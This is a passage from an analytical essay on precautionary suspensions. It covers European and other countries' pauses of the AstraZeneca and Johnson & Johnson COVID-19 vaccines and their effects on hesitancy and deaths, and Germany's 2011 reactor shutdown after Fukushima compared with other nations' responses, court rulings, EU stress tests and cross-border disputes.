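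Danish officials explained their decision to stop using AstraZeneca's vaccine by saying that the epidemic was under control, most older people were already protected and other vaccines were coming. They expected the decision to delay the end of the vaccination programme from late July to early August. With infection rates low, that delay was acceptable for most people under 40, who made up much of the remaining queue, but less clearly so for people in their fifties.

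The calculation treats a clot and an intensive care admission as equally bad. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication points out that it also ignores milder illness, long COVID and the benefit of not infecting others, all of which favour vaccinating at once. The clot figures were probably too low, which favours waiting. The UK government's *JCVI advises on COVID-19 vaccine for people aged under 40* gives 242 reports in Britain by 28 April and an average of 10.5 cases per million first doses across all ages, nearly the rate the Winton Centre had used for people in their twenties alone. Doubling every clot figure would double every wait in the table.

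The JCVI, the UK's vaccination committee, made its advice on people in their thirties conditional on local circumstances. The advice in *Use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 (AZD1222) vaccine* (2021) held only while infections stayed low, other vaccines remained available and the vaccination programme kept up its speed. If any of these got worse, the committee said, people in their thirties should take whichever vaccine they could get.

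Later figures support the EMA's conclusion that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit* (Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by the EMA, estimates that the vaccine prevented about 87,000 hospital admissions and 14,000 deaths in the EU and its neighbours by the end of 2021. Regulators had received reports of 503 cases of the unusual clots by July 2021. But the estimate assumes that people who took this vaccine would otherwise have gone unvaccinated, so it can't show whether Denmark was wrong to use other vaccines instead.

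### What the pauses did to confidence

Many scientists had warned that the pauses would frighten people away from vaccination. The pauses, or the news about clots, damaged this vaccine's reputation. YouGov polls cited in *Information and vaccine hesitancy* found that the share of Italians who thought the vaccine unsafe rose by 27 percentage points in about three weeks, to 43%. By June, eleven European countries had reported more hesitancy, mostly about AstraZeneca's vaccine, according to the *Overview of the implementation of COVID-19 vaccination strategies and deployment plans* (2021) from the EU's disease control agency, the ECDC.

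It is less clear whether people also turned against COVID-19 vaccines in general. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* uses a survey of 35,390 unvaccinated people in 28 countries to compare the 17 that suspended the vaccine with the 11 that did not, before and after 16 March. The share who said they were unlikely to accept any COVID-19 vaccine rose 5 to 7.5 percentage points more in the suspending countries, depending on the controls used. This is a large effect, given that the share was 23% across the whole sample. But the organisers recruited people through Facebook, and the data stop on 28 March, less than two weeks after most of the suspensions.

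The effect may not have lasted much longer than that. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) tracked survey answers week by week and found that hesitancy rose 4 points just after the suspensions, but most of that rise had disappeared a week later. The rise came from people with little trust in science, while those with a lot of trust hardly changed their minds. This is only partial confirmation, because the data appear to come from the same survey, and without a comparison group the study can't separate the effect of the suspensions from that of other news that week.

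Jain and Lorgelly compared actual vaccinations, rather than intentions, in 19 countries that paused and 9 that did not, up to the first week of May. First-dose uptake was 0.52 points lower in the countries that paused, and uptake of both doses was 1.49 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. They take this as a sign that regulators need not avoid a justified pause for fear of discouraging people from getting vaccinated.

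That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. The published significance level implies a margin of error of about six percentage points either way on first doses, and a drop of that size would be serious when only around a third of adults had received one. Doses were also scarce. If a nervous person refused an appointment, someone else in the queue took it, so uptake stayed the same even though demand had fallen. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for the number of doses each country received, but that adjustment can't show how many people would have refused if there had been enough for everyone.

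Both comparisons also have imperfect control groups, because people in Poland or Belgium read about the German suspension too. According to Carrieri and colleagues, Petersen and colleagues found in eight Western countries that part of the rise in hesitancy followed bans in other countries. If so, comparing suspending countries with the rest understates the combined damage from all the suspensions. It still gives some idea of how much damage one more country adds by suspending, which a health minister had to judge on 15 March, and the added damage seems fairly small.

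People could also refuse AstraZeneca's vaccine and still accept another. Carrieri and colleagues cite a study by Deiana and colleagues in which Italians switched to Pfizer's vaccine after the suspension. A Danish study cited in *Information and vaccine hesitancy* found that the reports of clots did not seem to reduce willingness to be vaccinated in Denmark, where the suspension became permanent. Trust in Danish institutions is unusually high, so this finding may not apply to other countries.

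### How many people died because of the pauses?

The pauses also delayed protection against the virus. Less than two weeks after France and Italy had resumed using the vaccine, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) estimated how many extra COVID-19 deaths the pauses would cause there, in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19*. Their model divides the population into people who can catch the virus, people incubating it, infectious people and those who have recovered. Each day 100,000 injections, 59% of which succeed, move people straight from the first group to the last. They ran the model 1,000 times over 500 days, with and without a halt, and compared the deaths.

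| Length of halt | Extra deaths, Italy | Extra deaths, France |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 260 | 130 |
| 7 days | 790 | 160 |
| 14 days | 1,700 | 430 |
| All 500 days | 9,000 | 1,200 |

Italy does worse mainly because the virus was spreading faster there, with each infected person passing it to an average of 1.16 others, compared with 1.02 in France. The real halts lasted about four days, so the first row is closest to what happened. When the simulated countries vaccinated at double speed after the halt, for as long as the halt had lasted, the extra deaths fell by about half.

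These figures are probably much too high. In the model, 1.5% of infectious people die each day and people stay infectious for 2.7 days on average, so about 4% of infections end in death. For a population as old as Italy's, the real proportion was nearer 1%. The simulated halt also stops all vaccination, although both countries kept using other vaccines. Correcting the death rate alone lowers the Italian figure for a three-day halt to about 65, and quickly catching up on missed vaccinations would lower it to around 30. The French results also look noisy, since extending the halt by four days adds only 30 deaths, while a further seven days add 270.

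Faranda and colleagues present their work as an order-of-magnitude exercise, and its main conclusion still holds after these corrections. Their estimate of at most about 300 deaths from clots in each country covers 500 days of vaccination, so it should be compared with a halt of the same length. Italy expected to miss 200,000 injections during a four-day halt. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, those injections would have caused two of the unusual clots. Even a few dozen deaths caused by the halt would outweigh the benefit of avoiding two clots, or of merely postponing them if the same people received the same vaccine a week later.

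### Countries that depended on this vaccine

Governments outside Europe reacted to the suspensions with far less information about the cases and usually fewer alternatives. Thailand delayed its first injections, then began them on 15 March, according to Lincoln Daily News. Indonesia postponed its rollout the same day to wait for the World Health Organization and cleared the vaccine on 19 March. *Why Countries Around the World Are Suspending Use of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 Vaccine* (Park, 2021) reported that Venezuela, which had not yet authorised the vaccine, announced that it would not do so.

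Cameroon announced on 18 March that it would not use the AstraZeneca doses it was about to receive, according to Motoring.co.za's *All the countries that restricted or suspended use of AstraZeneca and J&J*. The EMA gave its verdict the same day, and European countries were moving to lift their suspensions. The African Mirror reported that Cameroon's doses were due two days later through COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme. COVAX supplied many poorer countries, and in early 2021 most of the doses it had available were AstraZeneca's.

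The Democratic Republic of Congo lost the most time. It had received 1.7 million doses from COVAX at the beginning of March but put off using them because of the European suspensions. Vaccination began on 19 April, too late to use most of the doses before they expired in June, so the country gave up about 1.3 million of them for other African countries. Congo had paused without a known end date or a stock of other vaccines, both of which Germany had during its three-day pause.

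The April age limits also spread beyond Europe. South Korea stopped giving the vaccine to people under 60 on 7 April and resumed five days later for those aged 30 and over. The Philippines suspended it for under-60s on 8 April and announced on 19 April that it would resume. As in Europe, officials looking at nearly the same evidence set different age limits.

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, held an emergency meeting on 16 March because of the European suspensions, according to CIDRAP, and advised countries to keep vaccinating. By the reasoning behind the Winton figures, this advice was clearly right for health workers and older people, who were first in line and might have had to wait many months for another vaccine. It was less clearly right for young adults in places with little recorded infection. Many African countries have very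 young populations, and people there could easily have taken a European minimum age of 60 as a warning against the vaccine itself.

The effect of the suspensions on demand in Africa is hard to establish. Malawi burned nearly 20,000 expired doses in May 2021, which may partly reflect fear of the vaccine, but those doses had arrived less than three weeks before they expired. The vaccine's reputation had also suffered from a South African trial, described by Park, in which two doses were only about 10% effective against the variant then spreading in the region. Congo's delay is better evidence of the suspensions' effect, because its government cited the European decisions as the reason.

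### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) jointly recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which is built in a similar way to AstraZeneca's. They had found six cases of the same unusual clots, all in women aged 18 to 48, among 6.8 million people vaccinated. The FDA authorises vaccines and the CDC advises on how to use them. The EU splits these jobs between the EMA and national governments.

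The American states run their own vaccination campaigns, so they could have ignored the recommendation, but all of them stopped within about a day. With the recommendation, the agencies told doctors how to recognise the clots and warned them against heparin, a standard treatment that might make this kind worse. They also set an early date for a decision. Reuters' *Factbox-Some countries limit AstraZeneca vaccine use, U.S. pauses J&J shot* (2021) reported that an advisory panel would meet on 23 April to discuss the pause. The panel voted to resume, and the agencies lifted the pause that evening for all adults, with a warning about the risk to younger women.

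The Americans had the advantage of acting a month after the European suspensions, when the syndrome had already been described and had a suspected cause. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine also made up less than 5% of the doses given in the United States, and most people with a cancelled appointment could get Pfizer's or Moderna's instead. The pause therefore caused little disruption, which made a joint announcement easier.

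The pause was also easier to coordinate than what followed in other countries. Johnson & Johnson delayed its European deliveries on the day of the American announcement, before most EU countries had given any doses, so their governments never had to decide whether to stop. On 20 April the EMA found a possible link to the clots and again judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Deliveries resumed, and European countries went back to setting their own terms. Denmark dropped this vaccine too on 3 May, while others gave it only to older people.

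South Africa suspended Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on the same day as the United States. Nearly 300,000 South African health workers had received it, with no reported case of the clots. The American pause slowed vaccination in the United States slightly. South Africa was using no other vaccine, having given up on AstraZeneca's in February because of the trial results, so all vaccination there stopped for two weeks.

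## Fukushima: which countries stopped reactors and which did not

Germany ordered its seven oldest reactors to shut down within a week of the accident at Fukushima in March 2011. No other government outside Japan did the same. A few froze plans for new reactors or set a date for giving up nuclear power, but most inspected their plants and kept them running. As with the 737 MAX and AstraZeneca's vaccine, governments everywhere learned of the danger at about the same time and a large country acted early, but this time other countries did not follow it.

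On 11 March an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, from the electricity grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so pumps must keep cooling it. Diesel generators ran the pumps for about 45 minutes, until a tsunami flooded them. The waves reached about 15 metres, but the plant's design allowed for 5.7, according to *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster* (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016). Over the next few days the fuel in all three reactors melted, and well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

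### Stopping, freezing and setting an exit date

After the Fukushima accident, a government could stop reactors that were already running, freeze approval of new ones, or set a date for closing the last one. Accounts of the response often merge these three decisions. Stopping a reactor immediately removes its electricity from the grid. A freeze causes little disruption at first, because a new reactor takes many years to plan and build. An exit date leaves most of the burden to later governments, which can reverse the decision.

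| Country | Existing reactors | New reactors | Exit date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Shut seven in March 2011; never restarted an eighth that was already out of service | Had already ruled them out by law | End of 2022 |
| Japan | Stopped one after another for inspection; none running by May 2012 | In effect abandoned plans to expand | 2030s, under a plan of September 2012 |
| Switzerland | Kept running | Halted applications in March 2011 | 2034 |
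| Belgium | Kept running | No change | 2025, if it could find other electricity at a reasonable price |
| Italy | Had none | One-year moratorium in March 2011, then rejection by referendum in June | Not applicable |
| China | Kept running | Froze approvals from March 2011 to October 2012 | None |
| France, United Kingdom, United States, Russia, South Korea | Inspected and kept running | Continued to support them | None |

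According to Swissinfo's *Europe divided over nuclear energy*, the Swiss government asked its environment ministry to study three options: replacing old reactors, letting them run to the end of their lives without replacement, or shutting them early. In May the government chose the second option.

Italy had closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. Its government insisted that Fukushima would not affect its plan to build 13 new reactors, then declared a moratorium as polls turned against the plan. In a referendum already scheduled for June, voters rejected the return to nuclear power. *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (Bratt, 2012) attributes the result partly to disenchantment with the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, who lost three other referendums that day.

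China had 13 reactors running and about twice as many under construction. On 16 March its State Council suspended plans for further plants until inspectors had checked the existing ones, but kept its long-term policy of expansion (Murakami 2021, *Recent Nuclear Policy Trends in Major Countries Post Fukushima Accident*). The State Council lifted the freeze after 19 months, but allowed new plants only on the coast for the next few years.

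No one ordered a complete shutdown in Japan, but by May 2012 none of the 54 reactors it had before the accident was producing electricity. Japanese reactors stop regularly for inspection, and after the accident local opposition kept them from restarting. Grimston (2012), in *Energy special*, notes that the local prefect, rather than the regulators, decided whether a reactor could restart. Two reactors were running again by November 2012.

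Japan's plan to give up nuclear power was even less settled. Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced in July 2011 that the country would phase it out, but his chief cabinet secretary called this a private view. In September 2012, a government council adopted the goal of zero nuclear power in the 2030s, but the cabinet never fully approved the plan.

### Germany's three-month halt

German governments had already changed course on nuclear power twice. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to close each reactor once it had produced a set amount of electricity. In December 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, despite strong public opposition. The day after the earthquake, about 60,000 people formed a human chain from the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant to Stuttgart. Organisers had planned the protest before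 the accident, and Merkel's party faced a difficult state election in Baden-Württemberg, where it took place, two weeks later.

Merkel at first responded much as other leaders did, telling reporters that German plants were safe and did not face such an earthquake or tidal wave. On 14 and 15 March she suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes and announced that the seven oldest reactors would close for three months. She said that if a country as advanced as Japan could not prevent such an accident, this had consequences for Germany too.

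Merkel's government asked two bodies for advice during the halt. The Reactor Safety Commission, a technical body, judged German plants much safer than Japanese ones and recommended no major change of policy. The Ethics Commission, which Merkel set up after the accident under a former environment minister, considered whether the risk was worth taking. It advised Germany to give up nuclear power within a decade because less risky alternatives were available. In its report, the commission accepted that the risks had not changed since Fukushima but argued that people now perceived them differently.

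Merkel followed the Ethics Commission's advice. On 30 June parliament voted, by 513 of the 600 votes cast, to close the last reactor by 2022 (Uekoetter 2012, *Fukushima and the Lessons of History*). None of the reactors shut under the three-month suspension reopened. Their technical review was favourable, but by then the government was also asking whether Germany needed nuclear power. By contrast, Germany ended its 2021 halt to AstraZeneca's vaccine the day after a favourable review.

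Shutting down seven reactors for three months did little for safety. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, with five major meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At that rate, the chance of a meltdown from running seven reactors for three months is about 1 in 1,600. By comparison, one FAA engineer's estimate in 2019 implied a chance of more than 1 in 100 that three more days of normal 737 MAX flights would lead to a crash.

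Germany could have kept its oldest reactors running during a three-month review at a fairly small risk, even though a meltdown can do far more harm than a plane crash and these reactors may have been more dangerous than average. They were not exposed to Pacific tsunamis. Stopping a reactor also does not make it safe at once, since the Fukushima reactors melted after they had shut down.

### The countries that kept running

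The US Department of Energy announced on 15 March that its basic policy would not change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, ordered inspections and set up a task force. In July the task force made 12 recommendations and concluded that continued operation posed no immediate risk, because a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States.

Britain's chief nuclear inspector found no reason to curtail the operation of British reactors and described the earthquake and tsunami as far beyond anything Britain should expect. France inspected its 58 reactors and later required operators to protect the most essential safety systems against extreme natural events. Vladimir Putin, then Russia's prime minister, ordered an inspection on the understanding that nuclear power would continue. South Korea announced on 6 May that its plants had passed inspection,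 and it presented 50 safety improvements. Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, which had no nuclear plants yet, reaffirmed their plans to build them.

These governments were right that most of their plants did not face a 15-metre wave. Newer reactors at Fukushima Daini, about seven miles south of the damaged plant, survived the earthquake and tsunami without melting down. But a plant can lose its electricity in other ways, and the American review found weaknesses that had little to do with tsunamis. Hoffman and Durlak write that many US plants lacked reliable instruments for monitoring spent fuel, and that regulators had rarely revisited their 1960s and 1970s assumptions about external hazards. These were good reasons to order repairs. Whether they justified shutting plants until the repairs were finished depends on how likely an accident was in those months, and the rough calculation above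 suggests it was very unlikely.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident* reports that countries' policies on nuclear power diverged, while safety requirements rose throughout the world. Counting only shutdowns would miss the rise in safety requirements, which was more widespread.

### Why no cascade followed

Of the thirteen reactors that closed permanently in 2011, eight were German and four were the wrecked units at Fukushima, so almost no other country followed Germany's decision. The usual ways that one country's suspension leads to another's were all weak.

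Other regulators could learn little about their own reactors from the German order, because it reflected German politics and contained no new finding about reactor safety. Germany's own engineers did not think Fukushima had revealed a fault that required closure. In March 2021, by contrast, Germany published a count of rare brain clots in vaccinated people that every other health ministry had to take seriously.

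Ministers in other countries also had less reason to fear blame than during the vaccine suspensions, when another clot could be reported any day. A minister who kept reactors running in 2011 would probably never face a meltdown. Keeping them running did not isolate a country either. Italy suspended the vaccine in 2021 because it did not want to be alone in using it, but after the German shutdown, Germany was the country on its own. In Granovetter's terms, no other country had a threshold as low as one, meaning that none would act because a single other country had.

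Other countries could keep their reactors running after the German shutdown, since a reactor in France produces just as much electricity when one in Germany stops. A government that followed Germany would have had to replace the lost electricity, perhaps by buying it from neighbours that had kept their reactors on. European governments could also show they were responding without stopping any reactors, because energy ministers agreed on 21 March to run joint stress tests.

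Freezes and exit plans were easier to adopt than immediate shutdowns, and more countries adopted them. The dates only partly support Bratt's claim that other European countries followed Germany's lead. Switzerland decided on its exit on 25 May, five days before Merkel's coalition agreed on Germany's. Italy had scheduled its referendum before the accident. Belgium's decision in December came after Germany's, but it revived an exit plan that the country had dropped in 2009. Germany's halt in March may have made an exit seem more respectable, but the accident also reopened old national disputes, which is enough to explain most of the pattern.

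### Which explanations hold up

Many governments justified keeping their reactors running by saying the reactors were different from Japan's. This argument explains little about which countries stopped reactors, because engineers in Germany, which did stop some, made it too. Hoffman and Durlak coded official documents from the United States, France and Germany by the causes they gave for the accident. The safety reports in all three countries attributed it to an extreme natural event and recommended modest improvements. If technical advice had decided the matter, the three countries would have responded in roughly the same way.

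Hoffman and Durlak instead credit three features of German society: a renewable energy industry ready to replace nuclear power, activists who persuaded Germans that the accident concerned them, and the Ethics Commission's unequivocal advice. They cite Kepplinger and Lemke, who counted 211 stories in German newspapers linking Fukushima to German plants and 50 in French newspapers linking it to French plants. But the Ethics Commission reported at the end of May, ten weeks after the reactors had closed, so its advice can't explain why Merkel stopped them, though it can help explain why they stayed closed.

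Their account also relies on historical ties between Germany and Japan, going back to the German advisers Japan's emperor employed in the nineteenth century. *Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013) sets this idea aside because it had played little part in the German debate. That seems right. Merkel did appeal to a similarity between the two countries, but the similarity was that both were technically advanced, which was also true of France.

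*The impact of the Fukushima nuclear accident on European energy policy* (Wittneben, 2012) compares Germany with Britain and offers five reasons why they responded differently: imminent elections, heavier media coverage, growing trust in renewable energy, a history of resistance to nuclear power, and a feeling of closeness to the Japanese. The article is three pages long and covers only two countries, so it can't show how much each reason mattered.

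Elections best explain why Merkel acted so quickly. She reversed her policy less than two weeks before the vote in Baden-Württemberg, and Skea and colleagues report that her party's leaders saw nuclear power as a threat to their results and to any future coalition with the Greens. Scotland and Wales also held elections that spring, but the British government did not close any reactors to win votes. An election puts pressure on a government only if many voters already care about the issue. Merkel went ahead with the exit even after her party lost power in Baden-Württemberg, so she was evidently not thinking only of that vote.

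Dependence on nuclear power is a poor predictor of which countries decided to close their reactors. In 2009, nuclear power supplied 27% of Germany's electricity and 21% of Britain's, yet only Germany chose to give it up. China got about 2% of its electricity from reactors and could have shut them down more easily than almost any other country, but it kept them running. Dependence does seem to have limited how fast countries could phase out nuclear power. Belgium, which got more than half of its electricity from it, gave itself 14 years to do so and included an escape clause.

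Of these studies, Bratt's survey comes closest to a quantitative cross-national test. It divides 35 countries that had reactors or firm plans for them into five that chose to give up nuclear power and 30 that did not, then compares the two groups' averages.

| Measure | Five countries giving up nuclear power | 30 countries continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Public support for nuclear power, May 2011 | 30.0% | 39.4% |
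| Share of electricity from nuclear power, 2011 | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| Reactors in operation | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| Freedom House score (1 is most free, 7 least) | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Bratt concludes that public opinion is a good predictor of which countries gave up nuclear power, and that dependence, the size of the industry and democracy are not. The evidence on opinion is weaker than this implies. The poll covered four of the five countries giving up nuclear power and 16 of the other 30. Germany and Italy, where support was around 20%, account for the whole gap in average support between the two groups. The other two, Japan and Belgium, average 40%, slightly above the countries that continued, and support was higher in both than in France. The poll also took place in late May, after several governments had acted, so their decisions could have influenced opinion as well as the reverse.

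The strength of earlier opposition to nuclear power fits the cases better. Germany had the most powerful Green party in the world and a nine-year-old law to exit nuclear power, which Merkel had just changed. Italy had voted against nuclear power before, and Belgium had planned an exit. Uekoetter thinks Fukushima mainly accelerated the German decision, which he calls the last step in a long farewell, since utilities had also lost interest in building reactors.

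Polls cited by Skea and colleagues support this view. In 1991, 60% of Germans expected nuclear power to be a major energy source in 30 years, but by 2004 only 26% did. General attitudes changed only slightly after Fukushima. In Britain, 36% of people still supported new reactors in the summer of 2011, while 28% opposed them.

Japan and Switzerland fit this pattern less well. Skea and colleagues rate Japan's anti-nuclear movement before the accident as weak, although Japan had its own reason to change course because the accident happened there. In Switzerland, a referendum the month before the accident had favoured replacing old reactors.

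In their fullest comparison, Skea and colleagues score Japan, Germany and Britain on ten indicators, mostly as high, medium or low. They describe the scores as subjective. Germany and Britain differ on most of the indicators, but Germany is the only country outside Japan that stopped its reactors, so none of these studies can show which differences were necessary. The most likely explanation is that decades of opposition to nuclear power made an exit possible in Germany, and that a coming election made Merkel act within days.

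### What haste cost Germany in court

The German states carried out the shutdown. On 18 March 2011, Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to close its two reactors at Biblis for three months. RWE complied, then sued, and in February 2013 the state's higher administrative court ruled the order unlawful. Power Magazine reported that the court found the state ministry had not properly heard RWE before issuing the order and had exceeded its discretion. The ruling became final in January 2014, when a federal court dismissed Hesse's appeal, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*.

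Hesse could have avoided the first fault by giving RWE a few days to respond, and the risk was so small that the delay would hardly have mattered. The second, more serious fault was that the states had acted without independent advice on whether these particular plants were dangerous. The advice that came later was reassuring.

The ruling did not guarantee compensation for the other companies. EnBW, which owned two of the seven reactors, claimed €261 million and lost in 2016 because it had not immediately used every legal means to prevent the damage. In April 2011 it had publicly doubted that the halt was legal but said in the same statement that it would not go to court, as DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* reports. A company that cooperates with a hurried suspension may therefore lose its claim to damages.

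Most of the money that Germany eventually paid was for flaws in the exit law that parliament passed that summer. The Federal Constitutional Court, in a judgment summarised in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), ruled that parliament could cancel the 12-year extension without compensating the companies for the lost years. Parliament could also respond to a change in the public's awareness of a risk, even if Fukushima had revealed no new danger. But Germany owed compensation to RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall because the fixed closing dates left them unable to use up the electricity allowances they had received in 2002. It also owed compensation to companies that had invested in their plants after the 2010 extension, which the government reversed within months.

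Parliament tried to fix the law in 2018, but the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the amendment was inadequate. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall's share was the largest, at €1.425 billion, and RWE's was €880 million. E.ON was to get €42.5 million and EnBW €80 million. In return the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration claim, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

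The settlement was based on defects in the exit law, so the whole sum should not be counted as a cost of the three-month halt. Much of it still resulted from haste. The court found that parliament could have avoided the unused allowances by staggering the closing dates differently, without delaying the final exit. The payments for wasted investments arose because the government had extended the reactors' lives in December and changed its mind in March. The settlement cost about €30 for each person in Germany.

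## Fukushima: joint stress tests, border disputes and the effects of stopping alone

European governments that disagreed about stopping reactors after Fukushima still agreed to examine them together. On 25 March 2011, ten days after Merkel announced that Germany's seven oldest reactors would close, EU leaders asked for a joint safety review of every nuclear plant in the Union. These stress tests included countries that were giving up nuclear power and countries that planned to build more. The tests led to hundreds of safety improvements but no reactor closures.

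### How the stress tests worked

An association of European nuclear regulators drafted a shared specification for the stress tests in April 2011. ENSREG, the group of national regulators that advises the European Commission, agreed on it with the Commission on 24 May. Operators had to assess how much worse an earthquake, flood or storm each plant could survive than the one it was designed for. They also had to explain what would happen if the plant lost all electricity or the water that carries away its heat, and how staff would limit the damage if the fuel then began to melt.

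Plant operators submitted their answers by 31 October. National regulators checked these, ordered changes where they saw fit and reported by the end of the year. Experts from other countries then reviewed the national reports, as the Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Stress tests performed on European nuclear power plants* (2012) describes. More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries sent over 2,000 written questions and met for two weeks in Luxembourg. Teams of eight then spent three or four days in each of the 17 countries under review. A regulator could comment on the report about its own country, but the visiting team decided the final text.

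The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) counts 165 reactors: 132 operating in the EU, 13 that had closed since the tests began, 15 in Ukraine and 5 in Switzerland. According to EUbusiness, the reviewers visited 54 of the EU's 145 reactors and relied on reports and interviews for the rest.

The reviewers found serious weaknesses. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling water. Ten reactors had no instruments on site to measure earthquakes. In many places, operators had still not made improvements that countries had agreed on after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, even though Chernobyl had happened 25 years earlier. Countries also assessed natural hazards differently and had trouble working out how far a plant could go beyond its design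 limits, which was the main thing the tests were meant to measure.

National regulators nevertheless found no technical reason to shut any plant in Europe. The European Commission reported this conclusion and added that it had no power to make such a judgment itself. Countries had taken part voluntarily, and they remained responsible for carrying out the recommendations. The Commission estimated that improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor and €10 billion to €25 billion in total. It wanted most of the work done by 2015.

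Wenisch and Becker (2012), in *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants*, a study for Greenpeace, objected that the tests had no criteria for passing or failing. The criticism is fair, since even a reactor with less than an hour's margin could not fail. But a country that expected to keep its reactors was unlikely to volunteer for a test that could close them. According to Modern Power Systems, only Austria, which has no nuclear power, abstained when the countries' representatives endorsed the peer review.

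### Shared rules without a power to stop

In July 2014 EU governments revised their nuclear safety directive. New plants must meet the objective of preventing accidents and, if one happens, avoiding large radioactive releases and releases that happen too early for people to be protected. Plants licensed before August 2014 need only make reasonably practicable improvements toward that objective. The directive also requires a safety review of each plant at least every ten years and a joint peer review of a chosen topic at least every six years. It made parts of the stress tests permanent, but still gave no EU body the power to shut a reactor.

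Outside Europe, the main response was the action plan that the International Atomic Energy Agency's member states endorsed in September 2011. It called on countries to reassess their plants and encouraged them to invite foreign reviewers, but they could decline.

Switzerland, which had decided to phase out nuclear power, sought a firmer commitment in December 2013 by proposing a new paragraph in Article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The paragraph would have required countries to design and build plants to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time, and to apply the same objective when improving existing plants. Two-thirds of the countries voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and worked by consensus.

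The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, according to diplomats cited in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). Opponents said ratification by national parliaments would take years and delay improvements. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, thought that some governments could not have ratified it at home and that many feared the cost of refitting old plants.

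The conference adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. Its text, given in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), keeps most of the Swiss objective for new plants. Owners of existing plants are to make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in a timely manner. The declaration is not legally binding, but countries agreed to report on how they were applying it. In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, Wanner called the result a success.

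Rafael Grossi, who chaired the conference, warned that a two-tier system would be a clear loss. His worry was reasonable, because an amendment would have bound only the countries that ratified it. But the others would have kept their existing obligations, so it is hard to see how safety would have suffered. Governments chose a weak commitment from everyone over a stronger one from some.

### Asking neighbours to stop

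A country that closes its own reactors can still be contaminated by an accident across the border. Germany therefore asked its neighbours to close plants it had no authority over.

Fessenheim, France's oldest operating plant, stood on the Rhine opposite Germany. In March 2015 the French environment minister, Ségolène Royal, wrote to assure her German counterpart, Barbara Hendricks, that President François Hollande was committed to closing it by the end of his term in 2017, according to the German Federal Environment Ministry's *France remains committed to closure of Fessenheim* (2015). The plant closed in 2020, three years after his term ended.

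German pressure may have helped close the Fessenheim plant, but France had its own reasons. Hollande had campaigned in 2012 on cutting nuclear power's share of French electricity from about 75% to 50%, and for years France linked Fessenheim's closure to the opening of a new reactor at Flamanville. The dispute continued after the plant closed, and three years later German officials were objecting to a plan to treat slightly radioactive metal on the site, according to a Financial Times article republished by Ifri (2023).

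Germany had less success over Cattenom, a larger French plant near the German and Luxembourg borders, which is still running. Hendricks wrote to Royal to oppose extending the plant's operating life, and the German government described it as unsafe in an earthquake, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Env. min Hendricks against extending operational life of French nuclear plant*.

The dispute with Belgium had a clearer technical basis. Inspectors had found flaws caused by hydrogen in the steel pressure vessels of two reactors, Doel 3 and Tihange 2, and Belgium had allowed both to restart in December 2015. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission said it could not confirm that their safety margins were adequate. In April 2016 Hendricks asked Belgium to take them offline at least until further tests were done, a request that Reuters' *Germany asks Belgium to take two nuclear reactors offline* (2016)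 called an unusual diplomatic move. Tihange is about 60 kilometres from the German border, according to AFP's *Belgium rejects German call for nuclear plants closure* (2016).

Belgium's regulator said it was "surprised to learn" of the request. SONE's *German Minister Urges Belgium To Shut Down Reactors For ‘Further Investigation’* reports that the regulator remained convinced the reactors met international standards. Belgium still proposed more testing and kept talking to German experts. It shut Doel 3 in 2022 and Tihange 2 in early 2023, when its own exit law required. Germany was also in an awkward position because it allowed a factory at Lingen to export fuel to Belgian reactors that it wanted closed.

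Switzerland also repeatedly demanded that France close its Bugey plant, and in March 2016 the canton of Geneva filed a criminal complaint accusing the plant of deliberately endangering lives, according to Space War's *Germany demands France shut old nuclear plant near border*. Bugey is still running too.

Austria, whose voters decided in 1978 not to open its only nuclear plant, has challenged state aid for reactors in other countries. It asked EU courts to overturn the Commission's approval of British subsidies for the Hinkley Point C plant, and lost in 2020 when the EU's highest court confirmed that countries may choose nuclear power. In September 2025 it won a similar case about neighbouring Hungary's Paks plant, on grounds unrelated to reactor safety. The court annulled approval of the aid because the Commission had not properly considered whether Hungary could award the construction contract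 to a Russian company without a tender.

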